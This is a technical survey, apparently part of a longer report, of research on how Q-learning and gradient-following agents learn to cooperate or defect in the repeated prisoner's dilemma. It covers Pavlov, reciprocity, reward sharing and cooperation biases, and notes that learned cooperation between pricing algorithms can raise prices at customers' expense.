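The numerator is the gain from a betrayal, and the denominator is the loss from one round of punishment. The same comparison applies after mutual defection, when the Pavlov strategy is to cooperate. In the two situations where only one player has just defected, the partner is about to defect, and defecting too is always better because it earns P instead of S and restores cooperation sooner.

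With the standard payoffs the right-hand side is 1, so Pavlov is never stable there, as the previous section found.

Bertrand and colleagues use a different game, whose payoffs depend on a single number g between 1 and 2: T is 2 + g, R is 2g, P is 2 and S is g. Their experiments use g = 1.8.

| Game | T | R | P | S | Gain from betrayal | Cost of one round's punishment | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
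| Standard payoffs | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1, so never met |
| g = 1.8 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 2 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.125 |

In the second game, Pavlov can sustain cooperation if a learner gives the next round at least an eighth of the weight of the present one. This threshold is low because defecting gains little. The game is a donation game with 2 added to every payoff, in which cooperating costs 0.2 and gives the partner 1.8, nine times as much. At the experiments' discount factor of 0.6, Pavlov needs the benefit to be at least 2.7 times the cost, which corresponds to g of about 1.45. The paper's appendix varies g only from 1.75 to 1.9, where the benefit is between 7 and 19 times the cost, so its experiments cover only games in which cooperation is easy to sustain.

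### From defection to Pavlov

Learners could settle on a stable rule, but they may never reach it. Bertrand and colleagues prove that Q-learners can get from always defect to Pavlov. They study the strictest form of self-play, in which both players choose their moves from the same Q-table, and begin with the case of no exploration.

At the start, defecting has the higher entry in all four situations and both players have just defected. The example below shows the four entries that matter, using g = 1.8, a discount factor of 0.6, a learning rate of 0.1 and starting values that satisfy the proof's conditions.

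| Last round | Next move | Start | After 15 rounds | After 21 rounds | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both defected | Defect | 7.00 | 6.08 | 6.08 | 6.08 |
| Both defected | Cooperate | 6.10 | 6.10 | 6.76 | 6.92 |
| Both cooperated | Defect | 8.50 | 8.50 | 7.81 | 7.81 |
| Both cooperated | Cooperate | 8.00 | 8.00 | 8.00 | 9.00 |

In the first phase, both players defect every round and only the top entry changes. Each round gives a payoff of 2 and leads back to the same situation, so the first update has a target of 2 + 0.6 × 7 = 6.2. The entry moves a tenth of the way from 7 to that target, which brings it to 6.92. If the players kept defecting, it would fall toward 2/(1 − 0.6) = 5. After 15 rounds it drops below the entry for cooperating, which is still 6.10, and the players try cooperating.

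They now follow a rule that the paper calls lose-shift, which cooperates after mutual defection and defects in every other situation. Both players therefore alternate between cooperating in one round and defecting in the next. Two entries change in this phase. The entry for cooperating after mutual defection rises, since that move earns 3.6. The entry for defecting after mutual cooperation falls, since the copy defects too and the move earns only 2. In round 21 this second entry drops below 8.00, the entry for cooperating after mutual cooperation.

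From then on the players also cooperate after mutual cooperation, so they now follow the full Pavlov strategy. They cooperate in every later round, and the last entry rises toward 3.6/(1 − 0.6) = 9. The number of rounds in each phase is roughly inversely proportional to the learning rate.

Without exploration, the two players learn to cooperate with a copy of themselves, but they don't learn Pavlov's retaliation. They always make the same move, so neither ever betrays the other, and the entries for the two mixed situations never change. The players retaliate at the end only because they started out defecting in every situation.

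### Why the starting values must be optimistic

If the partner always defects, the correct value of cooperating once after mutual defection is 1.8 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.8, and that of defecting is 5. Learners with accurate estimates would therefore never leave mutual defection. In the example, the agent tries cooperation because its entry for cooperating starts too high, at 6.10. It earns 3.6 because the copy also tries cooperation in that round. A learner that switched before its partner did would earn only 1.8 and lower its estimate.

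With these payoffs, the proof requires the entry for cooperating after mutual defection to start between 5 and 6.5. If it starts at 4.5, the entry for defecting never falls below it, and the players defect forever. The entry for cooperating after mutual cooperation must start between 6.5 and 9, and above the starting value of defecting after mutual defection. If it starts at 6, the entry for defecting after mutual cooperation settles at 6.5 and is always higher, so the players alternate forever between cooperating and defecting, and cooperate in half the rounds. If it starts above 9, steady cooperation yields less than the entry predicts, and the entry falls.

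A designer can set the starting values in a table directly, but not those of a neural network. Bertrand and colleagues suggest training first with completely random moves. A random partner cooperates half the time, so the learner's values end up higher than mutual defection would justify. With g = 1.8, they are 7.25 for defecting and 7.05 for cooperating in every situation. These values don't satisfy the conditions of the proof, but the same updates still reach Pavlov from them in nine rounds, so the conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

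### Adding exploration

When the learners explore, the result holds only with high probability, and only if the learning and exploration rates are small enough. The theorem guarantees only that the learners reach either Pavlov or lose-shift, and two lose-shift players defect half the time, so it is weaker than the paper's title suggests.

To test the theorem, Bertrand and colleagues ran 100 simulations of 2,000 rounds for each combination of learning rate and exploration rate, all with optimistic starting values. Lower rates made cooperation more likely. At an exploration rate of 0.2, the agents didn't cooperate in any of the runs, which the researchers attribute to Pavlov no longer being stable. However, their equations still give cooperating an advantage over defecting at that rate. The advantage is only about 0.12, compared with 0.76 without exploration, so a few unlucky rounds could reverse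 it.

They also replaced the table with a small neural network, known as a deep Q-network. The network first trained against a random partner, then played itself with a discount factor of 0.8 while the exploration rate fell from 0.5 to 0.01. It went from always defecting to Pavlov, and it learned to retaliate last. For a while it cooperated even after one-sided betrayals, and it started to answer them with defection only around iteration 6,000. The experiment shows that agents without a table can also follow this path, but five runs in the same kind of friendly game are little evidence of how common it is.

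The main limitation, as the paper acknowledges, is self-play. Two copies that share a table change strategy at the same moment, and moving from defection to cooperation requires that simultaneous change. The paper cites simulations in which separate learners still cooperate most of the time, although they keep switching between strategies.

### Separate learners compared with people

Kasberger and colleagues gave each player its own table. They set T at 50, P at 25 and S at 12, and varied R and the discount factor. In each setting, they trained 1,000 pairs until neither player's strategy had changed for 100 million rounds, up to a limit of a billion rounds. Then they stopped the learning and recorded the moves in the next 1,000 rounds.

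They compared the results with those of people who played the same games for money in laboratories, where a random stopping rule replaced the discount factor. Most of the human data came from earlier experiments, and 240 new participants played the four most favourable games. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of cooperative moves, first for Q-learners with one round of memory and then for people.

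| | R = 32 | R = 40 | R = 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Discount factor needed for Pavlov** | never stable | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| **Discount factor 0.5** | 0 / 8 | 0 / 21 | 3 / 45 |
| **Discount factor 0.75** | 0 / 19 | 0 / 60 | 31 / 68 |
| **Discount factor 0.9** | 9 / 36 | 39 / 80 | 66 / 89 |
| **Discount factor 0.95** | 38 / 52 | 55 / 83 | 60 / 88 |

People cooperated more than the learners in all twelve games, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. The clearest case is R = 40 with a discount factor of 0.75, where people cooperated in 60% of their moves and the learners in fewer than 1%. Both Pavlov and grim trigger are stable in that game, so having a stable cooperative strategy available was not enough to make these learners cooperate.

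The comparison favours the learners in one way, because the human figures include the rounds in which people were still working out how to play. But people have a lifetime of experience dealing with others and can guess at a partner's intentions, while a Q-learner starts with only a table of action values.

People and learning agents also cooperated in different ways. In the four most favourable games, tit-for-tat, grim trigger and their variants made up 83% to 95% of the strategies that Kasberger and colleagues inferred from people's moves. Learners that always faced the same partner hardly ever used grim trigger, probably because a single exploratory defection ends cooperation between two grim-trigger players and leaves them little chance to learn the value of cooperating.

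In the game with the highest reward and discount factor, 64% of the learners had settled on lose-shift, the intermediate step toward Pavlov. Only 10% had reached Pavlov, and 6% played tit-for-tat. Cooperation fell from 66% to 60% when the discount factor rose from 0.9 to 0.95 because more learners got stuck on lose-shift, alternating between mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

Lose-shift is also easy to exploit. With R = 48, two players who use it average 36.5 per round. A player who always defects against it gets 50 and 25 in alternate rounds, an average of 37.5, and leaves the lose-shift player with an average of 18.5. The learners never learned to exploit it because they stopped exploring first.

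Starting values seem to matter less here than in the proof. Kasberger and colleagues used pessimistic ones, far below the value of permanent mutual defection, and five other choices produced much the same set of strategies. However, their learners begin with entirely random moves and explore less over time. This early randomness probably has the same effect as the random training that Bertrand and colleagues recommend. With the usual settings, a learner updates each entry about 20 times through random moves alone, which reduces the weight of the starting value to about 4%.

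### Small changes in training, large changes in cooperation

Whether more exploration helps learners cooperate depends on the game. When Kasberger and colleagues increased exploration fiftyfold, cooperation at a discount factor of 0.95 rose from 55% to 85% with R = 40 but fell from 38% to 8% with R = 32.

The paper describes Pavlov as an equilibrium in the game with R = 32, but no discount factor makes it stable there, because a betrayal gains 18 and one round of punishment takes away only 7. Some learners still settled on Pavlov under the original settings because they stopped exploring before they found out that betrayal gave a higher payoff. With more exploration, 92% of them learned to always defect.

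Longer memory did not consistently help either. With the usual amount of exploration, learners that remembered two or three rounds mostly cooperated less than those that remembered one. With the larger amount of exploration, R = 40, and two rounds of memory, cooperation was 97% at a discount factor of 0.95 but only 17% at 0.9. Grim trigger and Pavlov are stable at both discount factors, so a designer could not have predicted this difference from the conditions for stability.

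The learning rate has a similar threshold. At a learning rate of 0.05, about 70% of the learners in the four most favourable games always defected, compared with around 20% at higher rates. But in the self-play experiments, lower learning rates made cooperation more likely. This may be because slow learners keep their starting values longer, which helps if those values are optimistic and hurts if they are pessimistic.

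What agents learn also depends on how they are paired. *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the same study, reported that learners hardly ever choose grim trigger. The 2026 version limits this finding to learners with a fixed partner. When Kasberger and colleagues divided play into separate matches and drew partners at random from groups of ten, lose-shift disappeared and grim trigger became the main cooperative strategy. Cooperation also became rarer, staying below 10% unless the discount factor was 0.95 and R was at least 40.

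Dividing play into matches did not cause this by itself, because pairs that started new matches with the same partner behaved much as before. Lose-shift depends on two learners switching at about the same time, which is probably harder when partners keep changing. But the groups also trained for longer, and the study doesn't separate the two effects. The result matters for the forum proposal because its agents also meet many partners.

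In *Oases of Cooperation*, Barnett and Burden found the same fragility when they looked for training settings that encourage cooperation without leaving agents open to exploitation. Mutual cooperation appeared only in isolated regions of the possible settings, and small changes in the settings sharply reduced it. An experimenter who reports cooperation at one setting should therefore also report the results at neighbouring settings.

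## What agents that follow their own payoff gradient converge to

A policy gradient agent that can adjust only its overall chance of cooperating always lowers it, as the first section showed. An agent that responds to its partner's last move has two chances to adjust, one for each move the partner could have made. Its payoff gradient can then point toward cooperation, though it usually still points toward defection.

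### When it pays to cooperate a little more

Wolfe and Plotkin study agents that follow their own payoff gradient in the donation game. An agent cooperates with probability p after its partner cooperates and with probability q after its partner defects. They call p the agent's reciprocity and q its forgiveness. The difference r = p − q is its degree of reciprocity. Tit-for-tat has an r of 1. Always cooperate and always defect both have an r of 0, because neither responds to the partner's moves.

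Suppose you cooperate in a share x of the rounds of a long game. Your partner cooperates with probability p after those rounds and q after the others, so its own share of cooperation is px + q(1 − x), or q + rx. You gain b whenever it cooperates and pay c whenever you do, so your average payoff is

b(q + rx) − cx = bq + (br − c)x.

Cooperating more therefore raises your payoff only if br is greater than c, that is, if

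r > c/b.

With b = 1 and c = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5. Here are two partners, one on each side of it:

| Partner | p | q | r | Your payoff if you always defect | Your payoff if you always cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Lenient | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Both partners treat a cooperator equally well. The lenient one is kinder to defectors, and so gives you a reason to defect.

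Raising either your p or your q makes you cooperate more often, so both rise or fall together, depending only on your partner's r. This also explains why small selfish improvements usually lead to defection. If agents start with random values of p and q, their r averages zero and exceeds 0.5 in only one case in eight. Most partners therefore give you no reason to cooperate more, so you both cooperate less.

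With other payoffs, the threshold can depend on how much the players already cooperate. Mandal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive dynamics of eco-evolutionary repeated games*, derive the slopes for any payoffs when an agent faces a near-copy of itself. In the model of evolution they use, the slightly different mutant that earns the most repeatedly takes over the population. Balabanova, Duong and Hilbe (2024), in *Adaptive dynamics of direct reciprocity with N rounds of memory*, trace this model to Hofbauer and Sigmund in 1990. Again p and q rise or fall together, but with the standard payoffs, the formula gives a threshold of 0.25 when the players hardly cooperate and 0.67 when they nearly always do. Starting cooperation therefore takes less reciprocity than completing it.

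Defection is not the only possible resting place. Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2026), in *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games*, prove which reactive strategies are best replies to themselves when players don't discount the future. In the donation game, their theorem gives three groups:

- strategies that never forgive and have p no higher than c/b, which end in defection;
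- strategies that always return cooperation and have q no higher than 1 − c/b, which sustain it;
- strategies with r exactly equal to c/b, against which every reply earns the same.

Generous tit-for-tat at its limit of forgiveness lies where the last two groups meet.

### Equal and unequal learning rates

Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 agents with b = 1 and c = 0.5. The starting strategies covered all combinations of p and q evenly. At each step, every agent played everyone, including itself, and calculated the exact slope of its average payoff. Then all the agents updated their strategies at once, each by its slope times its learning rate. An error floor of 0.001 kept every probability between 0.001 and 0.999.

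In one version, every agent had a learning rate of 0.2. In the other, the rates were spread evenly from 0.01 to 0.39, so the average was the same. The agents with equal rates all converged to always defecting and earned almost nothing. Those with unequal rates approached generous tit-for-tat and earned nearly the maximum of 0.5 per round.

Both populations became less forgiving at first. Lowering both p and q raises the payoff of every strategy against the starting mix, even tit-for-tat. An agent near tit-for-tat with a learning rate of 0.39 loses about 0.06 of its reciprocity in the first step, while one with a rate of 0.01 loses less than 0.002. The fast learners soon gathered near always defect, which changed what the slow ones learned.

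Against a partner that almost always defects, forgiveness lowers an agent's payoff in nearly every round, but reciprocity affects it only after the partner cooperates by accident. In a population of only defectors, forgiveness falls 999 times as fast as reciprocity, and an agent loses at most about 0.0012 of its reciprocity before its forgiveness reaches the floor. A slow learner that started with high reciprocity has changed little by the time the others defect. It then loses its forgiveness but keeps its reciprocity, and ends up close to tit-for-tat. When all agents learn at the same rate, the reciprocal ones lose more of their reciprocity during the early decline.

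### The unforgiving period

Eventually every agent's forgiveness has reached the floor, and for a while only reciprocity changes. The population with equal rates enters this period with a higher average reciprocity than the other population but a lower maximum. The maximum matters more because two unforgiving agents start cooperating only by accident and keep cooperating only while each returns the other's cooperation, so a long run of cooperation needs two highly reciprocal agents.

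In the slope formula, one opponent with an r of 0.9 outweighs about one and a half defectors for an agent that always defects, but 42 defectors for an agent whose own r is 0.9. Highly reciprocal agents can therefore gain from becoming more reciprocal even when defectors greatly outnumber them.

Wolfe and Plotkin checked that the mix of reciprocity at this point decides the outcome. They then switched the population with unequal rates to a single low rate, and it still reached generous tit-for-tat. The other population still ended in defection after they switched it to unequal rates.

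They also proved a sufficient condition for each outcome. For the first, if the sum of (br − c)(1 + r) over all agents is positive, every agent gains by becoming more reciprocal, and the population reaches tit-for-tat in a finite number of steps. With these payoffs, a defector contributes −0.5 and a near-perfect reciprocator about 1, so a mixture of the two needs just over a third reciprocators to meet the condition.

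For the second, each positive term is given the largest weight it could have for any agent. If the total is still negative, the population reaches always defect. A near-perfect reciprocator has a weight above 60,000, so even one among 2,500 agents makes this guarantee inapplicable, although the population may still end in defection.

The proof for tit-for-tat assumes that forgiveness stays at its minimum, but in the full model forgiveness starts to rise before the agents reach tit-for-tat. When the unforgiving period began, neither simulated population met the condition for defection or the condition for tit-for-tat. The population with equal rates met the condition for defection by step 1,900, while the other became more forgiving before it met the condition for tit-for-tat. The evidence that cooperation rises therefore comes from simulation, and the proof only makes that rise plausible.

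### Reaching generous tit-for-tat and staying there

Soon after step 4,500, the most reciprocal agents began to forgive. Most of their payoff now depended on partners above the threshold, so any increase in cooperation raised their payoff, even cooperating after a defection. By step 5,800, every agent had a reciprocity of 0.999, and forgiveness averaged 0.41.

As average forgiveness neared 0.5, some agents could earn more by defecting, so they lowered their reciprocity. The rest then became less forgiving, and most of the exploiters moved back toward generous tit-for-tat. One agent out of 2,500 was still exploiting the others when the simulation ended at step 25,000. In a rougher continuation with 125 sampled agents, that agent moved back too.

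At the resting point, each agent's r equals c/b, so nobody's payoff depends on its own behaviour and the agents have no incentive either to leave or to stay. If they all share one strategy and one learning rate, and a disturbance pushes their r below c/b, Wolfe and Plotkin prove that they never return, provided the learning rate is not too large (0.2 is small enough). In a simulation of 250 agents, raising everyone's forgiveness by one millionth sent a population with equal learning rates to defection. The population with unequal rates recovered because its slow learners again preserved their reciprocity.

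They then ran 500 trials for each version, moving a random share of the 250 agents by up to 0.01 in random directions. With equal rates, no agent got back to a reciprocity of 0.999 in any trial, while with unequal rates, every agent did in every trial. This is good evidence of persistence after small disturbances, but the trials didn't include the harder test of adding a group of newcomers that always defect.

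The result also holds beyond the original settings. Wolfe and Plotkin varied b/c and the spread of learning rates in populations of 10, 100 and 1,000, with 25 runs for each combination. Cooperation became more common as b/c rose, and a wider spread made it possible at lower ratios. Some ratios were too low for any spread to help. Nearly all runs at a given setting ended the same way with 1,000 agents, but outcomes were often mixed with 10.

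Besides unequal learning rates, small random errors in each update can lead to cooperation. They brought a population with equal rates close to generous tit-for-tat, but they failed for isolated pairs. Of 1,000 pairs with these errors, 98.9% fell below 5% cooperation.

### Why pairs fail where populations succeed

McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin (2021) had already found a similar contrast in *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations*, using the standard payoffs, matches averaging 10,000 rounds, and 1,000 agents with full memory-one strategies. When each agent kept the same partner, the average payoff ended only slightly above 1, the payoff for mutual defection. When agents met a random partner before every update, the average first fell and then rose to 3, the payoff for full cooperation.

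In a fixed pair, what an agent learns depends entirely on how much its partner reciprocates. Two agents that always cooperate make the same early moves as two that play tit-for-tat, but they will learn to defect because neither punishes defection, while the tit-for-tat pair keeps cooperating. *Emergence of Exploitation as Symmetry Breaking in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Fujimoto and Kaneko, 2019) shows that two learners following the same rule can settle into cooperation, defection or lasting exploitation of one by the other, depending on where they start.

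A large population contains a few agents near tit-for-tat from the start. They can't stop the early decline, but they survive it, and the defectors who meet them learn that cooperation brings a higher payoff. McAvoy and colleagues simulated agents that all had the same learning rate, a condition that leads to defection in the newer model. Wolfe and Plotkin attribute the difference to the brief random encounters.

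The order of the calculations probably plays a part. In the older model, an agent updates after each encounter. If its probabilities are at zero, meeting a defector can't lower them further, but meeting a reciprocator can raise them. In the newer model, an agent averages over all its opponents before it updates, so many defectors can cancel out the effect of a few reciprocators.

Changing partners had the opposite effect on the Q-learners of Kasberger and colleagues, which cooperated less when they met partners from groups of ten, so a designer can't assume that mixing partners helps. The learning rules differ, but group size may matter too, since McAvoy and colleagues report that small groups need not reach full cooperation.

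With some payoffs, even large populations don't reliably learn to cooperate. McAvoy and colleagues tried T = 5, R = 4, P = 3 and S = 0, and agents didn't reliably reach the best average payoff in either fixed pairs or random encounters. The slope formula explains this result, because near mutual defection, cooperating more raises an agent's payoff only if its partner's r exceeds (P − S)/(T − P), which is 1.5 here, and r can't exceed 1. The same problem arises whenever T + S is less than 2P.

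### How far these agents are from trained networks

Wolfe and Plotkin's agents use the exact effect of every small strategy change on their payoff against the whole population. Real learners must estimate this effect from a limited number of games, and the paper leaves open what happens when they sample only some opponents. McAvoy and colleagues tested a simpler rule in which agents try a random nearby strategy and keep it if it earns more against the current partner. Large populations still did much better than fixed pairs, although some runs fell short of full cooperation. These agents also compared exact expected payoffs, so luck in individual games did not affect their choices.

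Two numbers can't describe Pavlov, grim trigger or most extortion strategies, because these strategies also depend on the agent's own last move. Wolfe and Plotkin acknowledge that extortionate strategies might change the unforgiving period, which determines the outcome in their model.

Neither study trains neural networks, and the biggest obstacle to applying the results to networks may be the starting conditions. Both studies begin with a wide variety of strategies, including some close to tit-for-tat. Networks that all start out choosing almost at random have an r near zero, so slow learning has no reciprocity to preserve. A designer who wanted to use this mechanism would first have to put reciprocal agents into the population.

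## Building in a bias toward cooperation

A designer can bias every agent toward cooperation instead of adding reciprocal agents to the population. The designer can do this through the game's payoffs, the reward the agent trains on, or the rule it uses to pick an action. Optimistic starting values, which helped some Q-learners, also bias agents toward cooperation, but further learning can erase the effect. All of these methods can make cooperation easier to learn, but they can also let a selfish partner exploit the agent.

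### More generous payoffs

The simplest way to favor cooperation is to raise its benefit b relative to its cost c. Defecting still earns more in any single round, but agents can now sustain cooperation with less patience and less reciprocity.

Changing the payoffs alone can make agents much more cooperative. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) reports 1,000 simulations of Q-learners for each of several values of g, a number between 1 and 2 that sets how attractive joint cooperation is. The agents learned mutual defection only when g was low. When g was high, they cooperated much of the time, even though defection was the dominant strategy at every value of g and the agents had no memory, so they couldn't retaliate.

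A selfish partner can exploit agents that learned to forgive when cooperation was well rewarded and keep forgiving when the rewards are lower. Suppose c is 1 and b is 4 during training, and the agents learn to forgive 60% of defections. A partner that always defects then earns 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 per round, less than the 3 it would get by cooperating. If the same agents move to a game where b is 2, defecting earns 1.2 and cooperating earns 1. A partner that maximizes its payoff will now defect, and the forgiving agent will lose 0.6 per round. One of the forum's commenters worried about this kind of move.

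### A share of the partner's payoff

A designer can also leave the game alone and train each agent on its own payoff plus w times its partner's. With the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, your reward becomes:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3 + 3w | 5w |
| **You defect** | 5 | 1 + w |

Against a defector, cooperating is better when 5w > 1 + w, or w > 1/4. Against a cooperator, it is better when 3 + 3w > 5, or w > 2/3. Cooperation is therefore dominant when w exceeds 2/3, so that the partner's payoff makes up more than 40% of the total weight.

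When w is between 1/4 and 2/3, you get a higher reward in a single round by doing the opposite of what your partner does. At w = 0.5, defecting on a cooperator gives you 5 instead of 4.5, and cooperating with a defector gives you 2.5 instead of 1.5. An agent that responds to these incentives defects on cooperators and cooperates with defectors, which is the reverse of reciprocity.

At w = 0.8, cooperating always gives you a higher training reward than defecting. A selfish partner can defect in every round and collect 5 each round while you earn nothing in the original game. Your training reward is still 4, and retaliating would reduce it to 1.8, so you have no reason to punish defection.

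The designer has removed the dilemma here without solving it. The agents cooperate because defecting no longer gives them a higher payoff in the table they train on, and they learn nothing about when to withhold cooperation. Concern for others also doesn't rule out dilemmas in general. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* points out, players who rationally pursue any goals, selfish or not, may all end up worse off than if they had not pursued them rationally.

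In the donation game, for example, sharing makes cooperation dominant only when w is above c/b. Two agents with w = 0.8 always help each other when c is half of b. When c is 90% of b, each prefers to defect, although both would be better off if they helped each other. Rewards for a good reputation or moral conduct need the same check, which is to write out the payoff table the agent actually trains on and see whether it still contains a dilemma.

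### Random and partly hidden concern for others

Another option is to vary the agents' concern for each other during training and then remove it. Baker (2020) tried this method, usually called RUSP, with neural networks in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*.

At the start of each match, the program sorts the agents into groups at random. Agents share reward only within their group, so two agents share none in about half of their matches. Within a group, random weights set how much of an agent's reward comes from its own payoff and how much from others'. Each agent sees a noisy version of these weights. The program draws the amount of noise separately for each agent, so one may see the weights exactly while the other sees only a rough approximation.

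Independent learners soon all defect, and then they never meet a cooperative partner to respond to. Baker tried to fix this by randomly sharing rewards between agents, which brings cooperative partners back. An agent that can't tell whether its partner is a friend or an opponent has to watch what the partner does and respond to that.

The payoffs were 4, 2, 0 and −2, which is a donation game where a cooperating agent gives up c = 2 to give its partner b = 4. With sharing, cooperation is dominant once an agent weights its partner's payoff more than half as much as its own. Given how RUSP draws the weights, this holds for an agent in about three-quarters of the matches in which it and its partner form a group.

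Training matches lasted 10 rounds on average and ended at random. For the tests, Baker fixed the length at 10 rounds and removed all sharing and uncertainty, so the agents played the original selfish game. He measured how often an agent defected against a copy of itself, and how many more times it defected against a partner that always defects than against one that always cooperates. An agent that always cooperates would score 0 on both measures, while tit-for-tat would score 0 on the first and 9 on the second. The second measure therefore distinguishes reciprocity from unconditional cooperation.

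Over 10 runs, agents trained without RUSP ended up always defecting. Agents trained with it learned to cooperate with each other and to punish the defector. They learned to cooperate faster when the blur could be larger. But reciprocity never emerged when group members shared reward equally and knew it. In that comparison, Baker set a low threshold for reciprocity, counting an agent as reciprocal if it defected just once more against the defector than against the cooperator.

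Blur helped only when it affected the two agents differently. When both saw the same blurred weights, they learned to always defect. When each saw its own random version, with equally strong blur, they cooperated with each other but often kept cooperating with a partner that always defected.

Training with earlier versions of the agents was also important. In normal training, each agent had a 10% chance of being an earlier version, picked at random from all those since training began. Baker compared runs with and without these earlier versions and found that including them made the emergence of reciprocity far more stable. This is probably because once all the current agents cooperate, they get no practice at retaliating against each other. Some of the earlier versions still defect, so the agents have to stay prepared to retaliate.

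These tests don't show how much a clever selfish partner could exploit the agents. Constant defection is the easiest form of exploitation to notice, and Baker's repeated prisoner's dilemma tests didn't include a partner that defects occasionally or learns how much it can defect without retaliation. The selfish game is also one of the situations that RUSP produces during training, so success there is not evidence that the agents would reciprocate in an unfamiliar game.

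### A margin in the choice rule

The tilt can also apply only at the moment of choice. The economist Olivier Compte studies this case in *Learned Collusion* (2025), using Q-learners without memory. Instead of simply picking the action with the higher value, they cooperate whenever

Q(cooperate) + b > Q(defect),

where b is now a fixed bias, not the benefit of cooperation. The learner still updates its values from its true payoffs, but it cooperates when the two values are close.

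In the main example, T is 2.5, R is 2, P is 1 and S is −0.5. The values are averages per round, so permanent mutual defection is worth 1 and permanent mutual cooperation is worth 2. The learning rate is 0.5, the discount factor is 0.95, and the agents keep exploring in 10% of rounds.

Without a bias, the learners go through long periods of defection. While their values lie between 1 and 2, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both push the agents toward cooperation, as with the memoryless learners described earlier. When only one agent defects, it earns 2.5 and the cooperator earns −0.5, which pushes both toward defection. The agents often alternate between these outcomes for a while and then return to cooperation together.

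If this disorder lasts too long, the repeated defections pull both values down to about 1. Further defection then no longer makes defecting look worse, so the agents are stuck unless both happen to explore cooperation at the same time. A bias helps because the agents return to cooperation before their values fall that far.

Compte ran 90 simulations of 10,000 rounds for each pair of biases, with starting values that slightly favoured defection:

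| Your bias | Partner's bias | Rounds in which both cooperate | Your payoff | Partner's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 16% | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 50% | 1.45 | 1.56 |
| 0.04 | 0.04 | 74% | 1.74 | 1.74 |
| 0.06 | 0.06 | 81% | 1.81 | 1.81 |
| 0.08 | 0.08 | 87% | 1.87 | 1.87 |
| 0.08 | 0 | 19% | 0.50 | 1.89 |

Suppose you and another designer each choose a bias to maximise your own agent's payoff. If neither agent has a bias, giving yours a bias of 0.04 raises its payoff by 0.29 and raises the other agent's payoff by more. The other designer can then raise their agent's payoff from 1.56 to 1.74 by also choosing 0.04. Neither of you can then gain by changing your bias if the other doesn't change theirs, so this pair of biases is an equilibrium. A bias of 0.06 for both agents is also an equilibrium.

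If both agents had a bias of 0.08, each would get a payoff of 1.87, which is more than under either alternative. But this isn't stable, because a designer who removes the bias from their own agent raises its payoff to 1.89, while the other agent's payoff falls to 0.50.

### How large the bias can be

The sharp fall at 0.08 follows from the learning rule. Against a partner that always defects, cooperating earns 1.5 less per round than defecting (P − S). Compte's averaged values give a single round a weight of 1 − δ = 0.05, so the value of cooperating settles 0.075 below the value of defecting. An agent with a bias smaller than this gap eventually stops cooperating with such a partner. With a bias of 0.08, it never stops, so a selfish partner can exploit it indefinitely.

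The ceiling on the bias is therefore (1 − δ)(P − S). This formula also fits a variant in which Compte raised S to 0.5, which lowers the ceiling to 0.025. In that game, an agent playing against an unbiased partner earned 1.38 with a bias of 0.02 but only 0.64 with a bias of 0.04.

The exact equilibrium is less certain than the ceiling. When both agents have a bias of 0.06, a designer who switches to 0.04 loses 0.01, a very small difference for 90 simulations. In runs ten times as long, the equilibria were at 0.02 and 0.04.

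Designers also don't always have a reason to add a bias. With a learning rate of 0.1, unbiased learners that started in defection never escaped it, even in the long runs. A designer gained nothing by adding a bias when no one else did, so having no bias was an equilibrium, with a payoff of about 1.00. A second equilibrium, at a bias of 0.06, had a payoff of 1.90. In long runs of the variant with S = 0.5, unbiased learners escaped defection easily and got a payoff of 1.83. A bias only made an agent easier to exploit, and the sole equilibrium was to have none. A designer gains from being the only one to add a bias when periods of defection are common but one agent can shorten them.

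### What noise does

Compte then made the payoffs depend on luck. Each agent receives either 5 or 0, minus 2.5 if it cooperates. The chance of getting 5 is 90% if both cooperate, 50% if only one does and 20% if neither does. The average values of T, R and P are the same as before, but S rises to 0. An agent sees only its own payoff, so it can't tell a partner's defection from bad luck.

The effect of noise on unbiased agents depends on whether both get the same random draw. With a learning rate of 0.1, they cooperated together in 23% of rounds when they shared each draw, but in only 8% when each had its own. A run of bad shared draws during mutual defection makes defecting look worse to both agents, so they may try cooperating at the same time. With separate draws, one agent usually tries cooperating alone, meets a defector and goes back to defecting.

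A bias toward cooperation nearly removes this difference. Both versions had equilibria at bias levels of 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08. At 0.06, agents with shared luck averaged 1.77 and those with separate luck 1.78, compared with 1.27 and 1.12 for unbiased agents in the same set of simulations. However, starting from no bias, a designer who added one alone gained at most about 0.05, so the incentive to do so is weak.

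### What rival designers would choose

Cooperation between agents can harm others. Compte also simulated two sellers who set prices in the same market. Each would earn 1.97 at the competitive price and 3.53 at the price that maximises their joint profit. Unbiased learners earned about 2.25. When each seller's designer could add a bias toward higher prices, the equilibrium bias raised each seller's profit to about 3.0, at the customers' expense. Neither seller had to communicate with the other or observe its price.

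How far self-interest leads designers to build in a bias toward cooperation depends on what they can choose. In *Spontaneous coupling of Q-learning algorithms in equilibrium*, Conjeaud (2023) let designers choose how their Q-learners explore in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and proved that every Nash equilibrium includes some cooperation. Carissimo (2025) found less cooperation among pricing algorithms whose designers choose the learning settings. The designers themselves would have to collude when choosing those settings to produce the highly collusive prices found in earlier work.

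The choice of what an agent learns from can also bias it toward cooperation. Han (2021), in *Algorithmic pricing with independent learners and relative experience replay*, replayed past experience to sellers in a way that took into account how they had done relative to their competitors. Sellers that were averse to falling behind settled on competitive prices, while more tolerant ones tended to charge more. This fits Axelrod's advice against envy, although here too the sellers' cooperation meant higher prices for customers.

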